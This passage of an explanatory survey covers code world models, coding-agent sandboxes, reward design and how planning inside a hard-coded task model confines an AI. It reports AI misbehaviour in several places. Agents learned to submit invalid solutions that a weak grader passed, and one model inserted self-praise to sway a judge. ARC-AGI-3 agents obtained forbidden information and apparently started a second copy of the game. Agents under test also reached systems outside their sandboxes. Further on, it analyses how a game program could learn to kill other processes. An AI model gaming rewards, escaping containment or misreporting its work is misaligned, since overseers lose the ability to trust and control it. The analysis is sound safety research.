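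Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak. Nine passed the tests, and the tiebreak never decided a game in the samples for any of those nine. Planners using them won 34.5% of their games, against a baseline of 49.9%, perhaps because the programs had other small flaws too. When the written rules included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed, and planners using them won 47.1% of their games.

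### How likely is a test to miss a rule?

Let r be the rule's rarity, meaning the chance that it shows up in one random game. The chance that it doesn't show up is 1 − r, so the chance that N independent games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Multiplying by the play cost gives the expected loss, which Aguilar Martín calls the danger:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ

If a rule comes up in 2.5% of games and missing it worsens play by 0.091, testing on 20 games leaves a danger of 0.091 × 0.975²⁰, or about 0.055. Testing on 100 games reduces it to about 0.007. The last column below shows a rule that is 25 times rarer, assuming that missing it would worsen play by the same amount.

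| Random games tested | Danger at 2.5% rarity | Danger at 0.1% rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| 40 | 0.033 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.033 |

More testing works well for the first rule. For the second, it takes about 4,600 games to reduce the danger to a hundredth of the harm the missing rule does to play, and developers wouldn't know to run that many because they don't know the rule is missing.

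The factor (1 − r)ᴺ is exact, but the loss in play caused by a fault has to be measured in experiments. That loss can't exceed the chance that the planner's search uses the faulty part of the program during a game, because until then the planner makes exactly the same moves as it would with the correct program.

Aguilar Martín designed the tiebreak to be both rare and important, and had trouble finding such a rule. He tried six others, five in Connect Four and one in the chess variant. The ones that strongly affected play all came up in at least 12% of random games, since random players usually also reach the positions that a planner can force. The danger is greatest in games where skilled players reach a phase that random players hardly ever do. It is unclear how common such games are, but many tasks outside games involve rare events that matter, such as a bank run or a brake failure.

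### Fixing a program with a missing rule

Showing the language model examples of the missing rule did not fix the problem. Aguilar Martín gave two versions of GPT-5.4 up to 54 real game steps in which the tiebreak applied, and neither worked out the rule in 12 rounds of repair. When he used 120 artificial positions instead, the larger model broke correct parts of the program, and the program's accuracy fell to 0.4%. In a separate run, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's wrong one. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine were right about nearly everything else. When he added the tiebreak to the written rules, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

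He concludes that the models translated rules they had been given rather than inferring new ones. A few trials with Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet gave the same result, but he leaves open whether stronger models or coding agents could do better.

He therefore recommends first completing the written rules before asking for a program. Second, he recommends testing the program on the positions a planner will visit, or measuring how well it plays. He demonstrated the need for this second step on Beacon, a small hidden-information game he designed so that random players almost never reach the final round. He wrote a faulty program that misjudged the opponent only in that round. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 of its matches. Replacing just one random game with a game between competent planners exposed the fault.

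A third remedy is to search deliberately for a position where the program goes wrong. In Beacon this took 17 positions, but in most games the number of positions to search grows exponentially.

These checks need a source of correct answers. Aguilar Martín had the true code for each game, but a developer with that code would not need a language model to write it. For a new task, developers would have to run the planner in the real environment and compare its predictions with what happens. That is practical for a video game but much harder for tasks where mistakes are expensive.

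### Small models as game programmers

Lehrach and colleagues relied on a large model and many calls to it. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to train the small model Qwen2.5-3B to write a game's code correctly in a single attempt (*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*). They first trained it to imitate finished programs for 23 games, then used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of tests its code passed. They tested it on seven other games.

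| Type of test | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is complete and compiles | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| Random games run without errors | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| Program follows the game's rules | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| Hidden information is consistent | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 47.3% | 53.2% | 66.7% |

Training mostly taught the small Qwen model to write code in the right form. It still broke the rules in most tests, as did GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. For the function that reconstructs hidden information, Qwen tended to write a stub that returned an empty list until the researchers penalized this. Some later programs contained a comment saying that the full logic was too difficult.

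Serapio and colleagues scored the programs but didn't test how well a planner would play with them. A language model wrote the scenarios for checking the rules, so some of the expected answers may be wrong. For now, small models don't look like a cheap replacement for large ones. They would save little money anyway, because a program only has to be written once. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on language models for his entire study.

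### When nobody has written down the rules

So far the language model has had a description of the rules. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, have no instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level is scored by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result, with the score capped at 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where a human took 10 gets 1%. This makes planning in a private model attractive, because only actions in the real game count.

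At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified the effects of single actions but failed to combine these observations. In one game, Opus identified that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it did not infer that it had to line up the container before pouring.

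An agent that writes a program to explain its observations has to state how they relate to each other, and it can check the program against all of them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a coding agent that keeps a Python model of the game, tests each revision against past observations, and regularly rewrites the code to replace special cases with simpler general rules.

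Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then tested which parts of that design helped. He compared four versions of the agent on the benchmark's 25 public games:

- The first keeps a written description of the game.
- The second must also maintain a program that simulates it.
- The third receives regular prompts to simplify the program.
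- The fourth also gets tools that replay every recorded action and check that the program reproduces each screen exactly, cell by cell.

All four versions could write and run code, so the first could use short scripts whenever they seemed useful. The scores in the table are out of 100. The tests with GPT-5.6 Sol came later, used an updated setup, and covered only the first and last versions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With a program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked program |
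|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

On its own, having to maintain a program raised GPT-5.4's score by four points at extra high effort and made almost no difference at high effort, but it lowered GPT-5.5's score at both settings. The version with exact checks did best every time, but it used between 1.8 and 3.4 times as much computation as the description alone, by Rodionov's measure. A stronger model usually made more difference than a different design. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with either version. It needed 10,111 actions with a description and 7,758 with a checked program, while the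 human baseline was 17,135. The checked program could therefore still be worth the extra computation where real actions are slow or expensive.

Each version played each game only once per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. One run with GPT-5.5 and a checked program scored 4.8 on a game where the description-only agent scored 90.6. Rodionov blames tunnel vision, in which the agent persists with a wrong idea of the game.

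The scores are also weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar games. The public games are easier than the private ones, and they came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been trained on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by letting it keep its earlier reasoning. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a semi-private set of games, with a standard setup that lets a model carry notes forward. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special setup.

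Rodionov's results give reason to reconsider Aguilar Martín's conclusion, because agents that complete these games must have inferred at least some rules that nobody told them. The agents could also choose their own experiments, whereas Aguilar Martín's models had to work from the examples he supplied. But replaying past actions has the same weakness as testing on sampled games. As Rodionov notes, a program that reproduces everything so far can still be wrong about a situation the agent hasn't met.

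### What this does to the contest

Code world models let planners use explicit rules in tasks no programmer has coded. If someone can state the rules completely, a language model can often turn them into a simulator within a few dozen calls, and the planner then plays about as well as it would with hand-written code.

The method doesn't help where the rules are unknown and experiments are impractical, as in a negotiation. Lehrach and colleagues leave even open-world games with free-form text to future work. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that as language models improve, they need an explicit simulator less in simple games.

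These programs also have features of both fixed simulators and learned models. They are ordinary code, but language models wrote them, and some keep changing while the planner uses them.

| Simulator | Author | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's rules engine | Programmers | When programmers edit it |
| Programs in Lehrach and colleagues | Language model | During repair, before play begins |
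| Programs in Rodionov | Coding agent | Throughout the game |

*Code World Model* (2026) goes further by making writing new code part of how the simulation runs. A coding agent responds to what the user wants to do by writing code that updates the state of a simulated world, and a video model draws the result.

Anyone who relies on the model being fixed therefore needs to know which version they are using. A program like those of Lehrach and colleagues can stay frozen once it is finished, so people can review it and treat it much like a hand-written simulator, as long as they compare it with the full rules. Reading the code alone may not be enough, because a missing rule leaves no faulty line.

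If the agent can edit the program during use, a review covers only the version that people read. The next revision may add kinds of objects or actions that nobody approved, which the planner could then consider. That undermines any safety argument based on what a hard-coded model can represent. In Rodionov's setup, the software that supervises the agent doesn't inspect the program or make the agent run the checks. Developers could lock the approved rules, as AlphaProof Nexus locks parts of a Lean file, but then the agent couldn't correct its model when it discovered a new rule, and discovering rules is most of the task in ARC-AGI-3.

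A coding agent may also look for information outside its own program. In early experiments, before Rodionov tightened the setup, one agent obtained information it was not supposed to have, and another apparently started a second copy of the real game, where it could try moves without affecting its score.

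## What does an exact code sandbox give a coding agent, and what does it leave open?

Rodionov's agents had to write simulators because they could not see the code of the games they played. In ordinary software work, a coding agent has the program and can run it instead of predicting what it would do. Developers give the agent a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that executes its commands. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes the resulting loop. The agent runs a command, reads the text output and uses it to choose the next command, while the files and running programs keep the effects of its earlier commands.

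### One bug fix, from report to passing tests

In a made-up example, a chain of shops complains that its monthly report crashes whenever a shop has sold nothing. The agent receives the complaint and a copy of the code.

| Agent's action | Sandbox's reply |
|---|---|
| Open the function that computes a shop's average sale | The code, which divides total sales by the number of sales |
| Run the function with no sales | Error: division by zero |
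| Edit it to return an empty value when there are no sales, then run the whole report | Error: cannot round an empty value |
| Edit it to return 0 instead, then run the tests | All tests pass |
| Submit the change | – |

The second error is more useful because it came from a part of the program the agent had not read, and running the report exposed it at once.

Each reply is exact because it is what the program did with those inputs and those versions of its supporting software. But 0 may not be the right answer. A shop with no sales has no average sale, and if head office averages the figures for all its shops, the zeros will lower the result. The tests check only that the report appears, so passing them doesn't show that 0 is correct. The fix may also fail on the company's own computers. If the live database returns a missing value for a shop with no sales, instead of the empty list in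 the test data, the report will crash again.

The second problem resembles the gap between simulation and reality in robotics. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that developers should treat the two as the same problem, and check separately whether an agent's observations, actions, transitions and rewards in testing match those in real use.

Researchers usually measure bug fixing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. A fix counts only if it passes the tests for the bug, which failed before, and the tests that already passed. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) collected 16,550 similar problems from 3,763 projects. The average fix changed about 19 lines. About two tests per problem checked the requested change, while 42 checked that everything else still worked. So the sandbox simulates the program's behaviour and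 the tests verify the fix, but very few of those tests check what the user asked for.

### Why the agent seldom searches

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent loop. The language model writes one command, the sandbox executes it, and the result is added to the history that the model reads before writing the next command. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or runs out of turns.

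AlphaZero searches before every move, but a coding agent normally runs a command in the sandbox and continues from the result. Developers could save the sandbox's state, try several commands from that point and restore the state after each one, as Nguyen and colleagues did with virtual desktops. Sun and colleagues say this is difficult in software engineering because running the environment is expensive and many actions are hard to reverse. An agent that is only editing code has less need for saved states, since it can usually undo a bad edit with another edit.

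When developers use more computation on a bug, they often have the agent make several complete attempts and then choose one. This is closer to sorting finished answers with a verifier than to comparing first steps with a planner.

The agent looks ahead mostly inside its language model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives an example in which an agent had to set up a mail server so that messages to a certain address reached a mailing-list program. The server kept rejecting the address as unknown. The agent's model wrongly predicted that a new routing rule would fix this, and the agent tried variations until time ran out. After the Qwen Team trained the model to predict the results of commands, it correctly predicted that the server checks whether an address exists before it looks at any routing rule. The agent then added the address to the list of known recipients and passed all the tests.

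The same training raised the accuracy of the model's explicit predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. It also raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.5% to 67.9%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 33.3% to 39.6%. These agents still worked in real environments. A learned model of what commands do helped them choose the next command, and real execution showed them when a prediction was wrong.

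### Execution as a source of reward

Sandboxes matter at least as much in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and the sandbox runs tests on its solution. The training program then turns the result into a reward, which in the simplest design is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to grade the code manually, so the process can run on thousands of problems.

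Training a coding agent requires many sandboxes. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on 16 problems at a time with eight attempts at each, so every model update required 128 sandboxes. The usual sandbox is a container, which packages a program with the right versions of all the other software it needs. Different projects need different containers, and those for SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,400 problems, take up 6 terabytes.

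Running code takes little time once somebody has built an environment for it. Yuan and colleagues measured an average attempt by their 7-billion-parameter model, using containers, at 355 seconds. Preparing the container took 91 of those seconds, and the agent's own work took most of the rest. A single command took about a quarter of a second, including communication with the container, and computing the reward at the end took 16 seconds.

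SWE-MiniSandbox reduces the resources needed to build a sandbox for each task. It gives each task a private directory and uses Linux features to hide all files outside it. Most Python projects need little special system software, so the tasks can share one Python installation and add only their own libraries, typically about 100 megabytes per task. The system compresses and reuses these libraries.

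| Measure | Containers | SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for SWE-smith (50,000 problems) | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified (500 problems) | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Time to prepare one sandbox | 91 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Average attempt | 355 seconds | 253 seconds |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified before and after reinforcement learning | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% |

The last three rows are for the 7-billion-parameter model. The agents learned about as much in the lighter sandbox, and Yuan and colleagues found the same with the two other models they tested. However, for training on SWE-smith, they kept only the roughly 20,000 problems whose projects worked with the default installation commands, and they still recommend containers for tasks with strict system requirements.

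Cheng and colleagues used one general sandbox of about 1.1 gigabytes for every task. The agent installs whatever else it needs as it works.

### Replacing execution with prediction

SWE-World, by Sun and colleagues, tests whether developers can do without real code execution. An ordinary sandbox carries out file reads, searches and edits exactly, since these need no special software. When the agent tries to run the project's code, a language model predicts the command's output, including any error message. When the agent submits its solution, a second model writes a report on which tests would pass and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

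The file operations stayed exact because a language model might invent files or their contents, which could badly mislead the agent. The two models learned from 26,000 examples of command output and 21,000 of test results, all from real executions by agents working in containers.

In the most direct comparison, the same agent, built on the model MiniMax-M2.1, attempted SWE-bench Verified with different sources of feedback. The researchers then ran the real tests on every solution.

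| Source of feedback when the agent ran code | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Real execution | 68.4% |
| SWE-World model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted but not specially trained | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted but not specially trained | 56.2% |
| SWE-World model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

Real execution solved 41 more problems out of 500 than the best simulator. The comparison also favors SWE-World, because its simulator is given the correct fix for each bug before it predicts anything, and a developer with a new bug has no such fix to supply. The agent never sees the fix, but the simulator can compare the agent's code with it, which is much easier than working out from scratch what the code will do.

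The larger of the two models that predict test results agreed with the real tests 77% of the time. When it predicted that a solution would pass, it was wrong 22% of the time.

SWE-World did much better as a source of training data. Sun and colleagues had the same expert agents produce 5,700 attempts with real execution and 5,700 with simulated execution, then trained a model on each set. The model trained on real execution solved 51.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on simulated execution solved 52.2%, or four more problems. A model trained on a mixture of both kinds, 9,300 attempts in total, solved 53.8%.

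Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised Sun and colleagues' main 32-billion-parameter agent from 52.0% to 55.0%. The best agent trained with real execution, FrogBoss-32B, scored 54.6%, which is two problems fewer, and it differed in more than its sandbox. These results suggest that simulated practice was about as good as real practice for agents of this size, although Sun and colleagues write that their agents significantly outperform those trained with real execution.

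The paper's highest score, 68.2%, came from having the agent attempt each problem eight times and using the model that predicts test results to pick the most promising attempt. Two other systems for choosing among attempts reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. But SWE-World's model is given the official tests and the correct fix when it chooses, so the score doesn't show how well the method would choose between fixes for a bug nobody has solved.

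SWE-World is therefore most useful for practising on old bugs. Many past projects no longer install or run properly, so other researchers discard the bugs from them. Sun and colleagues could use these bugs because each came with a known fix and SWE-World never has to run the code. But each command the agent tries to run, even one that would take a fraction of a second in a real sandbox, requires a call to a model with at least 32 billion parameters.

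### Models that predict what programs do

*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, introduced a more general model of this kind. Code World Model is a language model with 32 billion parameters that predicts what programs do. Despite its name, it is not itself a program like the ones the ARC-AGI-3 agents wrote.

Meta trained it on recordings of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. Each recording lists the values of the function's variables after every line. Given a loop that adds up the prices 2, 3 and 5, the model should write that the total is 2, then 5, then 10. It also learned from 3 million recordings of agents fixing bugs in containers, including failed attempts, because the model learns about the environment equally well from wrong and right commands.

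Code World Model scored 94.3% on the part of the CruxEval benchmark that asks for a function's output. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached 65.8% when it could produce several solutions and choose one. The SWE-bench score measures its skill as a coding agent, so it doesn't show that prediction can replace execution. In one of Meta's examples, the model writes a program, predicts what it should return for some test inputs, and compares those predictions with the results of running it.

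*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where such predictions fail. Writing out every variable after every line takes a lot of text, so the model can reach its output limit before it finishes tracing a program that runs for many steps. A computer can run a loop a million times in a moment. Many of the other mistakes involved variables that hold text, which Rahmani attributes to the way language models split words into pieces.

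Most of the decline in accuracy over long sequences came from the model losing track of which command ran next. When Rahmani supplied the right commands, the model kept the state accurate over long stretches. This is more hopeful than if errors accumulated at every step, because ordinary software can often supply the commands.

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) may ease the problem of length. It trains models to respond to debugger commands, such as stopping at a chosen line or stepping into a function. Meta's team had hoped such a tool could jump to a later line without writing out everything in between.

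The newer Qwen-AgentWorld predicts the output of both a whole terminal and coding tools. A judge model compared predictions from Qwen-AgentWorld and other models with real output and scored them from 0 to 100. The best score was 59.2 for terminals, from Claude Opus 4.8, and 68.5 for coding tools, from the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model. These scores aren't percentages of correct predictions, because the scale measures more than accuracy. They are far below what a real terminal would get, even though the judge didn't penalize errors in details nobody could predict, such as the number the computer assigns to a running program.

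The Qwen Team then trained an agent inside the simulator and tested it on real tool-use tasks. With no special instructions to the simulator, the agent's score fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on one benchmark and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on the other. The scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8% when the instructions described the hidden state of each environment and specified difficulties for the simulator to cause, such as a failed request or an incomplete answer.

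The team says its aim was not to save money. A simulator can produce a rare failure on request, such as a disk that fills up halfway through installing a program, so agents can practise for it. Engineers could arrange the same failure in a real sandbox, but they would have to build each case.

*InCoder-32B-Thinking* (2026) combines real execution with a learned simulator for industrial code, which has to run on specialised tools. Its system collects results from the real tools, trains a model to imitate the tools, and uses that model to generate training examples in bulk. It periodically runs the real tools again to check that the model hasn't drifted. This seems sensible wherever execution is slow but possible. Liu and colleagues caution that a simulator that does well against real execution still needs separate testing for environments where researchers have no execution to compare it with.

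### Passing the tests without doing the job

Training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, which may not be what the developers wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns the reward without doing the intended task.

SWE-World includes a small controlled comparison of two training runs in which a model predicted the test results for a coding agent's solutions. In the first run, the model reasoned through the tests before giving its verdict, and the agent improved steadily. In the second, the model gave its verdict immediately, which made it much less accurate. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter because it had learned to submit brief, invalid solutions that the model wrongly marked as correct. Each version was run only once, but the pattern is clear.

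Small mistakes do more harm in a reward than in ordinary feedback. An agent that reads a slightly wrong error message can try something else and recover. When Sun and colleagues trained the model that predicts command output to reason first, the share of problems solved by the agent using it rose by only 0.8 percentage points. But if the reward marks a failed solution as correct, training reinforces the failure.

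A similar problem arose while Qwen-AgentWorld was learning to simulate. A judge model scored its predictions, and Qwen-AgentWorld learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a statement that an operation had completed successfully with every field correct. The Qwen Team responded partly by giving a tenth of the weight to code-based checks, which this praise can't influence.

Real tests would have rejected the invalid solutions in SWE-World, but they don't show how an agent arrived at a valid one. An agent's copy of a project may contain the project's history, including the original programmers' fix. An agent that copies this fix will pass every test. During their evaluation, Sun and colleagues blocked the commands that reveal the fix. Cheng and colleagues, whose agents could use the internet, reworded their test problems to stop the agents from looking up answers, and read a sample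 of the attempts themselves.

Tests can also reject correct code. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. An exact sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it runs faulty tests as exactly as sound ones. Faulty tests are also a reason to be wary of small differences between the scores above.

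In the shop example, an agent that could read the tests might write code that returns the expected report for the month they use and crashes for any other month. Benchmarks like SWE-bench make this harder by hiding the tests that decide whether a solution passes. Hidden tests still wouldn't settle whether an idle shop's average sale should be 0, since whoever wrote them may not have thought about it either.

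### What the agent can plan about

AlphaZero can plan only about its game, but a coding agent plans with a language model, which learned about companies, people, networks and computers from its training text. Putting that model in a sandbox changes where its commands run but doesn't remove any of that knowledge.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an agent used a code sandbox for tasks that had nothing to do with programming. In one task, it had to answer questions about the properties of several compounds, given their chemical names. The agent first installed a chemistry package, which failed because of a version conflict. It then installed Java, found a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures, downloaded it and ran it. In another task, it had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The agent wrote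 a short program to count characters and find repeated words, and revised its sentences until they passed.

Most strong models did better with the sandbox. GPT-5's score rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics, though it fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, dropped from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics, so a model has to be fairly capable to benefit. None of the agents needed a new simulator for chemistry or history. The sandbox ran their commands exactly, and their subject knowledge came from the language model or the internet.

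A sandbox can provide containment by limiting what a running program can reach. The strength of that limit depends on how people set it up. Cheng and colleagues left internet access open because the agents needed it to fetch tools. Containment can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside their test environments. A coding agent's language model can represent an outside system even when the sandbox blocks commands to that system.

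## What does planning inside a hard-coded task model confine?

Planning inside a hard-coded task model confines what a program can reason about. Developers give the planner a model of one task, so nothing outside that task can appear in its plans. A sandbox instead limits what a program's commands can reach.

A Go program built like AlphaZero searches a tree that contains only Go positions joined by Go moves, so it can't find a plan that involves the computer or the opponent.

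In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes the formal game from the physical one. The formal game consists of positions, legal moves and a rule for deciding the winner. The physical game also includes an opponent who gets tired and a machine that needs electricity, so a human player could win it by distracting the opponent. The program searches only the formal game, but it runs in the physical world. A safety argument therefore has to show that the physical world doesn't influence the program's choices and that those choices do little harm there.

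That argument needs five conditions:

1. The search can represent only states of the task.
2. The program scores plans only on those states.
3. The learned parts of the program trained only on data from the simulator.
4. The program's physical side effects, such as the memory it uses, don't affect its training signal.
5. People use its output in a limited way.

Each condition supports a different conclusion about the Go program.

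| Condition dropped | Example | Conclusion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only task states | The list of moves includes commands to the operating system | The program can't plan anything except Go |
| Scores only on task states | A company scores games by how long customers keep playing | The program prefers a move only because it helps to win |
| Only simulator data | The networks also learn from players' chat messages | The program knows nothing about people |
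| No feedback from side effects | A game counts as a win if the opponent's program crashes | Training rewards only good Go |
| Limited use | A tournament uses the program's ratings of moves to accuse a player of cheating | A mistake costs only a game |

### What the search can represent and score

Suppose developers give the Go program an extra action that ends another program on the same computer. The state now has to include the amount of free memory, because the new action changes it. The search can then compare playing a move immediately with first ending the other program, then searching for longer and playing a better move. If the second option gives a higher predicted chance of winning, an ordinary tree search will choose it, even if nobody programmed it to seek memory.

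MuZero is a borderline case because it looks ahead with a learned model instead of the rules. Each branch of its search still represents a sequence of moves, and its training data contain only games, so the network can't learn about the computer or the opponent. This limit follows from the code in AlphaZero but depends partly on the training data in MuZero. It would disappear if developers trained the same kind of model on recordings of the wider world and gave it actions to take there.

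A Go program can also influence people even if it searches only Go positions. Suppose a company trains the value function to predict how many more minutes a customer will play. The search will then favor positions that keep customers playing, perhaps by letting them almost win. The program doesn't need any representation of a customer to do this, because the value function's scores already reflect how customers behave.

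If the rules of Go determine the score, the search can't exploit people in this way. It also can't plan to take control of its own reward, which researchers call wireheading. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) cites Daniel Dewey's argument that wireheading goes away if a system judges any change to its scoring by the scoring it had before the change. A Go planner meets this condition automatically because it scores every branch by the same rule, and no move can change that rule.

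### Keeping knowledge of people out

AlphaZero learned only from self-play, with no data from human games. Records of human moves contain some information about people, since a network that imitates human players has to learn their typical mistakes. Chat messages contain far more. A Go program trained on them might learn that some players make mistakes when they are angry or tired, and choose complicated positions against those players. It could still only place stones, but its choice of moves would depend on the opponent's state of mind.

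Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that there are safety reasons to build systems without models of humans. One is that a system that models people may learn what persuades them, which makes their approval weaker evidence that its output is good. A professional can independently check the moves of a Go program that learned only from the rules, but a program trained on professionals' opinions of its moves may have learned to make moves that look good to them.

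Some information about people still gets into the program. Developers who train 32 versions and keep the one whose play they like best are selecting for their own taste. But that choice conveys at most 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32, whereas training on a million yes-or-no ratings could convey up to a million.

The main drawback of excluding models of people is that the program can do fewer things. A Go tutor, for example, needs a model of what beginners find difficult.

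### Could a chess program learn to shut down other programs?

The best-known discussion of physical side effects took place in the comments under Shah's post about expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a system maximises expected utility if it chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. According to several mathematical arguments, if a system doesn't behave this way, some other strategy would do better in at least one situation and never do worse. Some researchers had taken these arguments to mean that a very intelligent system would pursue goals in the world, with the dangers that brings.

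Shah replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

It is possible to construct a function that gives the highest possible score to whatever a system does. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, but it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. The same construction fits a Go program that only plays Go and one that also seizes memory, so it is no help in predicting which to expect.

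Shah adds that Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic source for the worry that AI systems will seek resources and protect themselves, assumes from the start that the system has goals. One commenter pointed out that Omohundro's motivating example was a chess-playing AI. The commenter wrote that chess programs seem entirely goal-directed and have become superhuman, yet nobody has seen one kill other processes on its computer to free resources for a better game. The commenter suggested that safety researchers would learn more from reading the source code than from debating abstractions like "goal-directed".

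A reply claimed that a tree search for chess would never hit on killing other processes, though an evolutionary algorithm might. A further reply disagreed and described how AlphaZero could come to do it without representing other processes at all:

1. The search tree grows until the computer runs out of memory, because the programmers set no limit or set it wrongly.
2. The operating system frees memory by killing a program, and the one it kills may not be the chess program.
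3. The search uses the freed memory to examine more positions, so its evaluations improve and it wins more often.
4. Training reinforces whatever led to this, such as a habit of widening the search early in the game and deepening it later.

This commenter cited a precedent in which evolved noughts-and-crosses programs learned to create a board so large that their rivals ran out of memory and crashed. The commenter conceded that in AlphaZero the network might be unable to distinguish the benefit from random noise. The benefit would be easier to learn in a variant where the network directly controls how the tree grows.

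The commenter who had first raised chess replied that the story depended on details of the code and the operating system. Someone who thought about those details could prevent the problem by capping the program's memory or changing how the network controls the tree, but a theorem about goal-directed systems would not have led anyone to examine them.

### How training could reward a side effect

The memory example shows that training can favour an effect the program doesn't represent. So even if a search tree contains only chess positions, training may reward something besides good chess.

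It doesn't show that AlphaZero was at risk, and the published design lacks several of the necessary conditions. AlphaZero ran a fixed number of simulations before each training move, so extra memory would not have let it search more. Both sides in self-play used the same program, and if they shared a computer, any memory one side freed would have helped both. In matches, the search ran for longer and more memory might have helped, but by then the network had stopped learning.

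A Go program with a different design could be vulnerable. Suppose it trains against an older version of itself on a separate computer, and each search continues until time or memory runs out. Searching widely causes the operating system to kill another program in one game out of ten, and in those games the chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, so wide search wins 51% of games overall.

A difference of one percentage point is easy to miss, but training involves many games. With N games in each style, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error (its typical variation by chance) of about 0.71/√N. At 20,000 games in each style, this is 0.005, half the real difference, so the advantage would probably start to stand out. AlphaZero's chess training used far more games, so training on that scale could pick up a side effect that no programmer had noticed.

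Running a fixed number of simulations would remove this incentive. More generally, developers can make the result of a training game depend only on the networks, the rules and a list of random numbers chosen in advance. Side effects could then influence training only by making the computation fail.

Developers would still have to decide what to do with failed games. If they count a crash as a win for the other side, a program can win by making its opponent crash, as in noughts and crosses. If they discard the game, a program that is about to lose can keep the loss out of the training data by crashing. Rerunning the game with enough memory avoids both problems.

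The commenter who called this an implementation fault was therefore right that programmers can fix it, but they have to find each fault first. Proving the source code correct doesn't help if the fault is in the operating system.

The faults would also do less damage than the phrase "killing other processes" suggests. The Go program would learn a behavior that happens to free memory. If an engineer then capped its memory, the behavior would stop working, and the program couldn't search for a way around the cap because its search tree doesn't represent memory. A program whose task model included the computer could search for a way around it.

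Another commenter argued that such behaviour might appear only if programs ran for longer than they have so far. Someone replied by asking what mechanism would ever make Deep Blue start to behave this way. That is a good objection for Deep Blue, which didn't learn as it played. Running a fixed program for longer gives it no new habits, though further training might.

### Could a Go program acquire wider goals?

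The philosophical argument for confinement concerns what a program could come to want. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, consider the scenario in which a system like AlphaZero suddenly turns into a general agent, meaning one that can act in many different contexts. Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent can acquire new beliefs by itself, through learning.
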